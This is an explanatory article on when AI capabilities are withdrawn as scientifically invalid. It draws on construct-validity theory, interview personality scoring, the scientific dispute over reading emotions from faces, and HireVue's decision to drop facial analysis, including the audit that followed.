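# Withdrawing a deployed AI capability after it is judged scientifically invalid

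## What makes an AI capability scientifically invalid

Withdrawing an AI capability means ending access, for all or most users, to one thing a product or model does, such as labelling a face as angry. The rest of the product often stays in service. Companies sometimes withdraw a feature on scientific grounds, because the developer or its critics have concluded that nobody can show that it measures what its name implies. This differs from finding that the feature makes too many mistakes, and it leaves the developer with different options.

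Software that reads personality from job-interview videos can do well on its test and still not measure personality well. Retorio, a Munich company, advertised that its product reliably detects important personality traits even from short application videos. When journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tried it, glasses or a bookshelf in the background changed the result, according to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*. Researchers usually test such software by comparing its output with the ratings of human viewers. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful set of these ratings, in which at least three trained raters scored the traits of each of 646 people recorded answering interview questions. On questions that targeted a particular trait, the raters ranked people in much the same order, with consistency coefficients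 between 0.79 and 0.88 (1 would be perfect). But their average ratings correlated only weakly with the same people's answers to a personality questionnaire, at 0.22 for honesty-humility and 0.42 for extraversion. A model that copied the raters perfectly would get a perfect test score, but its output would have the same weak correlations with the questionnaire answers, which means sharing between 5 and 18 per cent of its variance with how people describe themselves.

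The questionnaire is not fully reliable either, since job applicants flatter themselves. The low correlations therefore don't prove the raters wrong. They show that the two measures of personality disagree considerably, and a model's high score against one doesn't establish which is closer to the trait. Researchers have not agreed on which measure to use. Zhang and colleagues train and test models on the raters' scores, while *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (2026) notes that the AVI Challenge, a competition for such systems, switched to self-reported traits for 2026.

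### From construct to prediction

Psychologists faced this problem with paper tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that early test theory treated validity as a correlation, so a test was valid for whatever it predicted. That works when the tester cares about an outcome anyone can look up, but not for anxiety or creativity, where no outcome can show whether the test is right. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that testers can't observe directly and instead infer from signs. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct its makers say it does.

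Cronbach and Meehl imagined a tester who counts dots in a patient's copy of a drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks the count against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They remarked that counting dots may be just as good or as poor a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. The psychiatrist's rating is the standard only because the tester chose to use it as one.

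*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to computing. To measure a construct, designers pick a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, such as income for socioeconomic status, pupils' test scores for a teacher's effectiveness, or health spending for health need. From the proxy they derive a label, the answer attached to each training or test example. The developer then scores the model's predictions against the labels.

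For COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants, the construct is the risk of reoffending and the proxy is arrest. The label records whether police made a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years, and the prediction is a score from one to ten. Test accuracy measures how well the score matches the arrest record. A model could predict arrests perfectly and still misstate offending, because police arrest some innocent people and never catch some offenders. In the interview case, the construct might be conscientiousness, the proxy is the impression a candidate makes on a trained viewer, and the label is the average of several viewers' ratings. A low error on the 130 people whom Zhang and colleagues held back for testing would show only that the predictions were close to those ratings, not that the ratings measured conscientiousness.

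More data of the same kind does not help, and Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the reason in one line of probability. Let *o* stand for everything on record, labels included, and *z* for the hidden trait. Take any rule *q*(*z* | *o*) that assigns traits to records. The joint distribution is then

*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

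and adding up over all values of *z* gives back *p*(*o*), whichever rule one chose. Two accounts that attribute opposite traits to the same people can thus fit the records equally well. Suppose an employer has a model that accurately forecasts how long staff will stay. A short forecast might reflect a lack of diligence, or it might reflect poor working conditions and better offers elsewhere. The staffing records are the same in both cases. To choose between the two accounts, the employer needs a new kind of measurement or an assumption that it can defend on other grounds.

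Some inferences from images have a scientific basis. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that has a clinical definition and leaves visible marks on the retina, which specialists can grade in photographs. Accuracy figures are meaningful here because there is an explanation of why the label tracks the disease. But the evidence covers only detection in photographs, and a clinic that wants to base treatment on the output needs further evidence.

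### What counts as evidence

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) made standard the view that validity belongs to how people interpret and use a score, not to the test itself. The same applies to a model's output. One number can be a sound forecast of staff turnover and an unsound measure of character, so whether a model is valid depends on what its output is taken to mean and how it is used. Messick named two ways a measure can go wrong. It may leave out part of the construct (underrepresentation), or something unrelated to the construct may affect the score (construct-irrelevant variance). The bookshelf is a nearly pure case of the second.

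A measure should at least give the same answer twice when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher, Tim Clifford, whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. But a consistent measure can still be invalid. The interview raters agreed with each other quite well, yet there was still doubt about what they were rating.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Income alone, for example, misses an artist who has a large fortune but earns little. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct that are already somewhat trusted. A statistical model gave Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, a low score, while her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all rated her highly. That disagreement counts against the model.

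Agreement between measures is weak evidence of validity, though, when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from any other tool that treats arrests as crimes. A result in *AVI-Personality* may have the same problem. The raters' trait scores explained 18 to 27 per cent of the variance in recruiters' judgements of job competence, compared with 3 to 11 per cent for self-reports, and Zhang and colleagues read this as support for the raters. But the recruiters had watched recordings of the same interviews, and the figures would look much the same if both groups were responding to a confident manner.

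Discriminant validity tests the reverse, that a score does not correlate with things it should be unrelated to. For example, if a measure of socioeconomic status correlated perfectly with gender, it would be measuring gender instead.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts other things that the construct ought to affect and that the designers did not build in. For a conscientiousness score, that might be whether people meet their deadlines a year later. Matching a new set of raters would not count. Jacobs and Wallach explicitly distinguish predictive validity from accuracy on examples held back from training, which is how an engineer will understand the term.

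Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the scores. For example, when school districts fire teachers over pupils' test results, teachers teach to the test, and the results come to mean something different. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that nobody should use a measure where its effects compromise values worth upholding. Messick took the narrower view that bad effects count against validity only when they come from something the measure omits or wrongly includes. Messick's view is more useful for classifying withdrawals, because without his distinction every harmful feature would count as invalid.

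All of this also holds beyond tests of people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to language models that grade text in place of human judges.

Evidence supports validity by degrees. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which the theory holds to be irrelevant, and 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity. Squaring the correlations attributes at least 16 per cent of the reliable variance to something other than creativity and, more tentatively, at least 36 per cent to creativity itself. Creativity's true share therefore lies between 36 and 84 per cent. Whether such a wide range is good enough depends on how the score will be used. Calling a capability invalid means judging that the evidence falls short of what its name and its use require. From the practitioner's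 standpoint, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test.

### Five grounds for withdrawal

Critics of an AI product often begin with bias or privacy. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that they skip the prior question of whether the product works at all. For example, auditors of hiring tools mostly checked that the tool passed protected groups at 80 per cent or more of the usual rate, and rarely mentioned whether anyone had validated its predictions. Raji and colleagues started with a repository of over 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. They selected 283 in which a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm, and classified the failures by type. Because the repository only covers things that went wrong, it can show the variety of failures but not how common failure is. The argument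 has had some effect since. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the classification for general-purpose AI, and Mukundan and colleagues point out that guidance from the US standards institute NIST now names construct validity.

Two of the categories in that classification are failures of validity. Some tasks are conceptually impossible because the construct is unsound. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer "criminality" from a person's appearance. An open letter from the Coalition for Critical Technology replied that the only plausible link between the two comes from bias in the category of criminality itself. Other tasks are practically impossible because the available input doesn't capture the construct, even though the construct is sound. Crime has a fairly fixed definition,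 but police records can't show where it happens, since victims report it unevenly and officers record it where they patrol. Similarly, people have emotions, but their faces may not reveal them.

Most of the other categories involve a system that performs badly at a task it could in principle do. For example, hundreds of hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, which is a real condition. Outside researchers then found the model poorly calibrated in other hospital settings. A capability may also be withdrawn because it is biased or intrusive, or because it is unprofitable.

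The most useful question for telling these cases apart is whether a more accurate model would remove the objection. "Accurate" can mean closer to the labels or closer to the construct, which is what the labels are meant to measure. Asking the question in both senses separates cases that a single answer would group together.

| Ground for withdrawal | If the model matched its labels better | If it measured the construct perfectly |
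|---|---|---|
| The construct is unsound | The objection stands | No such measure can exist |
| The construct is sound, but this input does not carry it | The objection stands | The objection goes, though only other input could get there |
| The model is inaccurate | The objection goes | The objection goes |
| The model is biased or intrusive | The objection to bias goes if the bias lies in unequal errors, and stands if the labels carry it; the objection to intrusion stands | The objection to bias stands where real differences between groups are an unjust basis for the decision; the objection to intrusion grows |
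| The product does not pay | It stands unless customers will pay for accuracy | The same |

Intrusion is the objection people most easily mistake for invalidity, because matching the labels more closely fixes neither problem. The right-hand column shows the difference. A camera that could actually read a worker's feelings would resolve the scientific objection but make the privacy objection stronger. A person can consistently raise both objections, but they are separate arguments that need different evidence.

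Real cases seldom fit a single category of failure. Raji and colleagues describe IBM's marketing of its Watson system for cancer care. Fragmented patient records made parts of the task close to impossible, engineers used invented patients in place of real ones, and IBM's marketing claimed far more than the product could do. The cancer centre MD Anderson cancelled its contracts after spending $62 million without results. Validity, engineering, marketing and money all played a part, and we can't tell from the cancellation alone how much each contributed.

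### Weak signals, and the choice of remedy

Raji and colleagues hold that if a product does not work, there is nothing to weigh and it has no place on the market. But whether a product works is rarely a yes-or-no question. The interview raters' correlations with self-report were low but above zero, and a weak signal can still improve a decision. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. Mukundan and colleagues also accept that an association arising from a common cause can support useful forecasts within a given setting.

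A score may predict who will stay in a job, but that does not show that it measures diligence. An employer who relies on the forecast has to call it "likely to stay a year" instead of "diligence", and has to show that it holds for the people it will be applied to. A good record among past employees does not establish that, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The score also has to add something to what the employer already knows, which psychologists call incremental validity. The evidence that interview videos do this is unimpressive. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best systems combined several sources, such as picture, sound and words, and beat systems that read only the transcript by a modest margin.

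Restriction and repair are alternatives to withdrawal. Restriction keeps a capability but limits who may use it or for what. Repair changes the model, its target or its instructions for use so that it can stay in service. Mukundan and colleagues consider an employer who wants to reject applicants automatically based on a one-year retention forecast, which managers read as a sign of poor diligence. Their assessor would remove the word "diligence" from the reasons given to applicants and from the guidance for managers, and would withhold automatic rejection until evidence supported it. These changes might leave the model itself unaltered. Any narrower use of the forecast would need separate approval.

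The choice should depend on the evidence. If a claim has no defensible meaning, Mukundan and colleagues would have the institution reformulate or withdraw it. If the meaning is clear but the evidence is thin, the institution can gather more evidence, narrow the use or hold off. Evidence that supports a bounded use permits only that use. Cronbach and Meehl proposed similar rules for paper tests. They wanted negative findings on a published test to serve as a "stop sign" until someone reconciled the test with the construct or gave the test up, and they wanted unpublished tests kept to research until they had shown some validity. They also wanted anyone who repaired an old test by changing its scoring to validate it on fresh data, as they would a new test.

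When evidence directly contradicts the interpretation, changing the product is not enough. Mukundan and colleagues would have the institution suspend the use and reopen past decisions about the system's subjects, the people it assessed, many of whom never used it themselves.

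## Whether faces reveal emotions

The best-known AI features that companies have withdrawn on scientific grounds labeled people's emotions from pictures of their faces. They depended on the claim, which psychologists have disputed for decades, that a few emotions each move the face in a distinctive way, so that an observer or a camera can infer the emotion from the movement.

### Ekman and Barrett

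Charles Darwin matched certain facial expressions to emotions in 1872, and the American psychologist Paul Ekman turned the idea into a research programme. In the 1960s Ekman went to Papua New Guinea to study the Fore, many of whom had seen little of the outside world. He and his colleagues told them short stories about emotional events and asked them to choose the photograph of a face that fitted each story. The Fore mostly chose the faces that Americans would have chosen. Ekman concluded that all humans share expressions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

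Ekman's successors hold that each emotion has a prototypical expression, which for anger means lowered brows, wide eyes and tight lips, and that other processes then alter it. People suppress what they feel, for example, and cultures have rules about who may show which emotions. Ekman's successors therefore don't claim that angry people always scowl. Two of them, Keltner and Cordaro, wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one to "any and every experience of emotion".

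Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, sees the variation as part of emotion. In her account, "anger" names a varied family of episodes, and the brain constructs each one from the situation and past experience. Facial movements depend on what the person is trying to achieve, so a scowl may help in one quarrel and a smile in another.

Both accounts predict that some angry people will scowl, so finding that some do does little to decide between them. The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* points out that the correlations between situations and faces are above zero and below perfect, which rules out only the extreme version of each account. The two sides still disagree about how large the variation is and what causes it. A software developer can ignore the cause, because an employee who hides her anger out of politeness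 and one whose anger never took the form of a scowl look the same on camera.

### What the 2019 review found

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined how much emotional expressions vary. Its five authors came from psychology, neuroscience and computing, and two of them, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, listed their own earlier experiments among those that had treated posed faces as real expressions. The group wanted to know whether the evidence was strong enough to support the ways companies, courts and security agencies were using it, and said they were not passing judgment on Ekman's theory. Microsoft, which later retired its emotion-recognition feature, was then describing emotions on its website as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

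Software that detects a smile and reports happiness is estimating a conditional probability, *p*(happiness | smile). Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for trusting such an estimate. The expression must appear often when the emotion is present (reliability) and seldom when it is absent (specificity). Both results must hold across studies and populations (generalisability). There must also be independent evidence that the people studied were in that emotional state (validity). For the first two conditions, they used a scale from work by Haidt and Keltner, one of whom is a leading defender of universal expressions. Rates of 70 to 90 per cent count as strong support, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak.

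Reliability was weak on this scale. The review's largest statistical summary of how people move their faces during emotional episodes, by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2018), covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of episodes, and the figure for single emotions ranged from 11 to 35 per cent. Observations outside the laboratory look similar. In two studies of winning judo fighters, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the eye-wrinkling smile that many psychologists take as the mark of real happiness. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Sears and colleagues had families filmed at home for four days and found that children scowled in 16.2 per cent of the situations classed as angry. The children raised their voices in 42 per cent and whined in about 21 per cent, perhaps because a parent can ignore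 a face more easily than a noise.

Barrett and colleagues could say much less about specificity, because most studies did not report how often the face appeared without the emotion. Where researchers did measure it, specificity was poor. Bennett and colleagues held down the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry, and 24 per cent made the anger face while 54 per cent made the surprise face. When a masked stranger approached, 13 per cent made the fear face and 37 per cent made the joy face. Some of the infants may not have been angry or afraid, but that uncertainty doesn't make it easier to infer emotion from a face.

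The evidence for universality came mostly from a different kind of study, in which people look at faces and say what emotion they see. Elfenbein and Ambady's 2002 meta-analysis pooled 87 of these studies, with more than 22,000 participants. Depending on the emotion, viewers gave the expected answer 72 to 93 per cent of the time for faces from their own culture and 58 to 88 per cent for faces from other cultures. However, about 95 per cent of the studies used posed faces, and about the same share had viewers choose from a short list of words. Someone who has to match a story about anger to either a scowl or a smile can get it right by ruling out the smile. When given other stories, people called the same scowl "determined" or "puzzled".

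Agreement fell when researchers used less restrictive tasks or studied more remote societies. Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, see the wide-eyed gasp, which is supposed to show fear, as a threat. The Hadza of Tanzania, who live partly by hunting and gathering, picked the expected face more often than chance only when the faces they were choosing between differed in how pleasant they looked. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) concluded that there was little evidence of universal emotion perception among them. Barrett and colleagues found no systematic studies of how people in remote societies move their faces when they feel an emotion.

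Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because testing whether scowls express anger requires knowing who is angry. No bodily measure can establish this. When people are angry, their skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and patterns of brain activity that distinguished emotions in one study have failed to do so in the next. Researchers therefore ask people what they feel, ask observers, or assume that a snake causes fear. The accuracy reported in this field is agreement between such judgements. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which a psychiatrist's ratings became the standard for rigidity because a tester chose them. Emotion researchers have nothing comparable to the lesion an eye specialist can point to when grading diabetic damage.

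Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile without knowing the person and the situation, and that commercial products detect facial movements, not emotions. They did not conclude that faces are meaningless, since people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict and faces carry plenty of other social information. A second observer can check a label such as "brows lowered" against the picture, but the picture alone cannot confirm the label "angry", which also describes something outside it.

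### What a scowl is worth

A perfect scowl detector would still be a poor detector of anger. Its accuracy at detecting anger can be calculated from how often angry people scowl, how often other people do, and the base rate, meaning the share of moments in which people are angry.

Only the first of these has a measured value. InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a new paper by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, says that people in Western studies scowl in 35 per cent of angry episodes. That equals the highest figure for any emotion in the 2018 meta-analysis, so it is not unfairly low. The other two inputs are assumptions that people scowl in 10 per cent of the moments when they are not angry, since they also scowl when they concentrate or are confused, and that they are angry in 10 per cent of all moments.

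In 1,000 moments there are then 100 angry ones, of which 35 come with a scowl. The detector misses the other 65. Of the 900 moments without anger, 90 also come with a scowl. The detector raises 125 alarms, and 35 of them, or 28 per cent, are right. In general, if *s* is the rate of scowling in anger, *f* the rate at other times and *b* the base rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

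The result depends heavily on the two assumed numbers.

| Scowls when angry | Scowls at other times (assumed) | Moments that are angry (assumed) | Anger missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 10% | 65% | 28% |
| 35% | 2% | 10% | 65% | 66% |
| 35% | 20% | 10% | 65% | 16% |
| 35% | 10% | 1% | 65% | 3% |
| 35% | 10% | 50% | 65% | 78% |
| 16.2% (children at home) | 10% | 10% | 84% | 15% |
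| 100% (hypothetical) | 10% | 10% | 0% | 53% |

Even if every angry person scowled, nearly half the alarms would be false, because people are calm far more often than they are angry and sometimes scowl when calm. The lack of false-positive rates in the research literature is a serious gap, because the detector's alarms would be right two times in three with a rate of 2 per cent, but one time in six with a rate of 20 per cent. How often people are angry matters as much. A detector that did tolerably well on furious customers at a complaints desk would produce almost nothing but false alarms in a quiet office.

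Overall accuracy does not show any of this. With the original inputs, the detector classifies 84.5 per cent of moments correctly, but a program that never reported anger would be right 90 per cent of the time.

Better computer vision can't improve these figures, because the calculation already assumes that the software detects every scowl. Real systems miss some. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs had to identify facial movements in everyday images, and their accuracy, measured against human coders, fell below 83 per cent. Newer programs may well come closer to the figures in the table.

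The calculation simplifies by treating everyone alike, although a friend may know that one person scowls only when furious and another scowls while doing crosswords. It also treats each moment separately, although a camera has many chances to catch a scowl during a long quarrel. Watching for longer would catch more anger, but it would also pick up more scowls from people who were just reading.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. InternetUA reports that a Texas court sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes showed guilt. According to the outlet, the finding by Barrett and colleagues that a face cannot reveal feelings or guilt helped to stop her execution in 2022, though an appeals court declined this year to overturn the conviction. An emotion-recognition system would have relied on no better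 evidence than the Ranger did.

### The case for the face

Critics say emotions are only weakly linked to their predicted faces, and defenders of universal expressions have a good reply, that most links in psychology are weak. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the studies again. Counting only studies that had coded full expressions, movement by movement, they found an average effect size of 0.13 for co-occurrence and concluded that emotions and their predicted faces have no meaningful association. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) used the same meta-analysis's figures to reach the opposite conclusion. It put the association at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and above 76 per cent of the effects reported in meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

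Both sides can draw on the scowl example. With the original inputs, the correlation between scowling and anger across the 1,000 moments is 0.23, and a scowl nearly triples the probability of anger, from 10 to 28 per cent. This shows that feelings and faces are connected. But 72 per cent of scowls occur without anger, so an employer who treats each scowl as a sign of anger will usually be wrong. The 2023 reply is persuasive against the claim that faces carry no information about emotion. It doesn't justify a product that labels one person's emotion at one moment, because a comparison with other research findings doesn't show how often such a label is correct.

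The broadest evidence for universality comes from a 2021 study in *Nature*, in which Cowen, Keltner and colleagues analysed 6 million online videos from 144 countries. They trained a neural network to recognise sixteen kinds of facial expression and measured which kinds appeared in which situations. Each kind was associated with particular situations, and these associations were about 70 per cent the same across twelve regions of the world. That result would be hard to explain if expressions were purely local conventions. However, the network learned its categories from people's judgements of faces, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The study therefore shows that faces which observers describe in similar terms appear in similar situations. Felt emotion is a plausible explanation, but so is a shared sense of which expressions suit which occasions.

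*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) gets closer to felt emotion. It compared people's facial expressions with their emotional experience, using 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they were shown. The analysis identified twelve dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one experience from another. A second neural network then measured 36 kinds of movement, including putting a hand over the face, to determine what each dimension consisted of. Twelve dimensions are far more than Ekman's six prototypes would suggest, so the study supports a link between face and feeling but undermines the short list of emotions that most commercial software used. The study describes tendencies across tens of thousands of reactions, which can be real and still leave most individual readings uncertain, as with the scowl.

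Smaller studies suggest that some emotions show on the face more reliably than others. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019) compared the faces that Japanese adults made in response to photographs with those they made in response to written scenarios. The target emotions all showed clearly with photographs, but only happiness and surprise did with scenarios. Professional actors working from detailed scenarios did little better. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), only three of thirteen emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) had even moderately reliable and specific facial expressions. Scenarios did not reliably produce a distinct expression of anger, which security staff or call-centre managers might most want to detect, in either study.

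Both of those studies used deliberate expressions. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) instead tried to make people angry, joyful or sad during video calls, and recorded both their faces and their own reports of their emotions. As intended, people reported the most anger in the anger condition and the most sadness in the sadness condition, but the measurements of facial anger and facial sadness did not differ reliably between conditions. Facial joy was lower among the sad speakers but no higher among the joyful speakers than among the angry ones, so anyone relying on those measurements would have judged the angry speakers about as cheerful as the joyful ones. The method of measuring faces may have missed subtle movements, but a commercial product could miss them too.

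### Adding voice, words and situation

People rarely judge emotion from a face alone, so the obvious next step for a developer is to add other evidence. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues recommended following the same people through many situations while recording their voice, posture, gait, heart rate and surroundings. They thought only such a rich set of measures was likely to classify emotions well.

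Adding a second sign to the scowl example illustrates the gain. Suppose that a raised voice occurs at the same rates as a scowl, 35 per cent in anger and 10 per cent otherwise, and that the two signs are independent of each other both when a person is angry and when they are not. An alarm that requires both signs would be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a scowl alone. But both signs appear in only 12 per cent of angry moments, so the system would miss the other 88 per cent. A better model would weigh the signs instead of requiring both, and its developers could adjust the balance between false alarms and misses. They would still need a way to find out which alarms were false.

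The main difficulty is that added context can improve a model's score without making it better at detecting what anyone feels. In the study of actors, one group of people rated the photographs with and without the scenario, and their judgements changed when they could read it. A model given the scenario will therefore better match raters who have read it. Its score would rise even if the people in the pictures felt nothing, which may well be true of actors. To show that a combined system reads felt emotion, a developer would have to compare its output with people's own reports from the time, and show that the face improved the prediction beyond what the words and the situation provided. People can misjudge or conceal their feelings, but self-reports at least come from the person whose emotion is in question.

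### What machine learning inherits

Researchers had hoped that machine learning would settle the argument between Ekman's camp and Barrett's by showing, from enough faces, whether emotions fall into a few universal types. According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues reviewed machine-learning studies from both camps in their 2026 paper and found that the models had instead reproduced the assumptions and examples their designers had built in.

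In an early demonstration in 2005, a program assessed the *Mona Lisa* as 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry. These figures add up to 100, leaving no room for the possibility that she felt no particular emotion or was just posing for a portrait. A classifier trained on a fixed list of emotions will divide any face among those emotions. If its training examples are actors posing Ekman's prototypes, it will also score well on new pictures of actors posing them, and its designers may take the score as support for the theory that supplied the poses.

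The same problem affects researchers who expect variety. They can collect faces from varied scenarios, let an algorithm group them without labels, and find variety. The study of professional actors, which Barrett co-wrote, partly did this. She also helped found the theory that emotions are constructed, so she is a party to the dispute she reviews. But the criticism applies to her own camp's models too, which makes it harder to dismiss as partisan.

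*Labels and Emotions* traces how the psychology of expression and machine learning came to fit each other. Psychologists already worked with pictures of faces and single-word labels, the form of data that machine learning needs. Once engineers had taken over the categories, the categories changed, and people began to treat a visible expression as a pointer to a deeper signal that a good enough algorithm could extract. Mukundan and colleagues' equation for hidden traits shows why more pictures won't reveal whether that signal exists. Records of faces and labels are equally consistent with the theory that the labels name feelings and the theory that they name a shared habit of describing faces.

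According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues propose testing competing theories on the same varied data, which would include voice, words and context. Labs on both sides would then have to make predictions about the same people, and neither side could choose only the examples that suited it.

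## When a developer's own figures count against a feature

Outside researchers supplied most of the evidence against reading emotions from faces, but in two other withdrawals the key figures came from the developers. HireVue, which sells job-interview software, stopped scoring applicants' facial movements after finding that the scores barely improved its predictions. OpenAI took down a program for detecting AI-written text because of its low accuracy, which the company had published at launch. Neither company said that the input could not show what it was trying to measure, so the cases help to distinguish invalidity from redundancy, as at HireVue, and from ordinary inaccuracy, as at OpenAI.

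### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue's customers ask applicants to record answers to a fixed set of questions. Most customers have people review the videos, but about 20 per cent were using software to score them when Kahn interviewed the company for *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The software analysed applicants' language, speech and facial expressions, according to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). It then estimated how well each person suited the job and rated traits such as "dependability" and "emotional intelligence".

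In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law. In the complaint, *In re HireVue*, EPIC questioned the validity of the company's algorithms, calling them "secret, unproven". EPIC also argued that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for collecting applicants' biometric data, accused it of falsely denying that it used facial recognition, and warned that models built on data from an employer's top performers can perpetuate past bias.

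EPIC quoted HireVue as saying that facial expressions made up 10 to 30 per cent of a candidate's score. In a statement defending its methods, HireVue instead called them a "very small percentage" of the characteristics its models reviewed. It added that the models used only factors that were "scientifically validated as being predictive of job performance".

HireVue dropped the feature in March 2020, according to SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, and announced the decision the following January. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (December 2020), an outside review that HireVue commissioned, noted that the company no longer built facial features into new models but was removing them from existing ones only as each came up for annual review. HireVue may therefore have scored some applicants' faces months after March.

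Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, wrote in the announcement, *Industry leadership*, that language analysis had improved greatly and that adding non-verbal data to it no longer brought significant predictive power. Zuloaga told Kahn that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent to a model's predictive power in most cases, and about 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

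### What a second source of information adds

These are figures for incremental validity, which psychologists usually measure as the rise in the share of variance that a prediction explains once it draws on the extra source. Suppose an employer has one score for what applicants say and another for how their faces move. Let *w* be the correlation between the word score and later job performance, *f* the correlation between the face score and performance, and *c* the correlation between the two scores. Adding the face to the words then raises the explained variance by

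gain = (*f* − *cw*)² / (1 − *c*²)

If *w* is 0.40, *f* is 0.20 and the two scores are unrelated, the face score adds 4 percentage points to the 16 per cent of variance that the words already explain. If the scores instead correlate at 0.5, the gain is zero, because the words already contain everything in the face score that predicts performance. The gain is also zero if the face score is random noise, with *f* and *c* both at zero. An employer therefore can't tell from a small gain whether the second measure is redundant or worthless.

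According to HireVue, facial data was redundant. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do "align closely" much of the time, though facial movements correlated with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter. Independent research also finds that such models rely mainly on words, although it tested predictions of personality, not job performance. Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues recorded 710 people in mock interviews for *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) and found that verbal features, not faces or voices, explained most of the variance in personality. In SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, most models trained on interviewers' ratings also gave more weight to verbal behaviour, such as the length of answers.

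Kahn did not report what HireVue's percentages were percentages of, which matters for the larger figure, 4 per cent. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a later study by HireVue staff (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues), examined models that used only text. Their scores correlated 0.24 on average with performance measures at five organisations. If facial data supplied 4 per cent of the variance that a fuller model explained, adding them would raise that correlation to about 0.245. If they added 4 percentage points of variance, it would rise to 0.31, a gain that many employers would pay for. The smaller figure, 0.25 per cent, is negligible on either reading.

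The 0.25 per cent figure also does not contradict the 10 to 30 per cent that EPIC quoted, because the first measures contribution to accuracy and the second measures weight in the score. A model can divide the weight between two sources that carry the same information. Removing one then shifts its weight to the other, and most candidates keep roughly the same rank. But if the facial features were noise, up to 30 per cent of the score was moving candidates up or down for no good reason. HireVue could have distinguished these possibilities by comparing the same applicants' rankings with and without the facial features.

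### What the auditors checked

HireVue published ORCAA's audit in the same announcement and quoted its finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA, a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had examined only the ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the custom ones, which predict outcomes that an employer chooses, such as sales. It considered validity only where it affected fairness, checking whether the models accurately predicted the ratings that trained reviewers would have given or the results of psychometric tests. They did, but this doesn't show whether the reviewers could judge "adaptability" from a video.

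ORCAA interviewed people with a stake in the system, including advocates for minority and neuro-atypical candidates. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. ORCAA also took HireVue's word on which remedies were in place. Several outlets accused HireVue of presenting this narrow review as general approval of its system, which Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, disputed. The audit recorded two worries about facial analysis, neither of which concerned its validity. They were that it might make candidates uncomfortable and that the system would send people with head or face coverings to human review more often than others.

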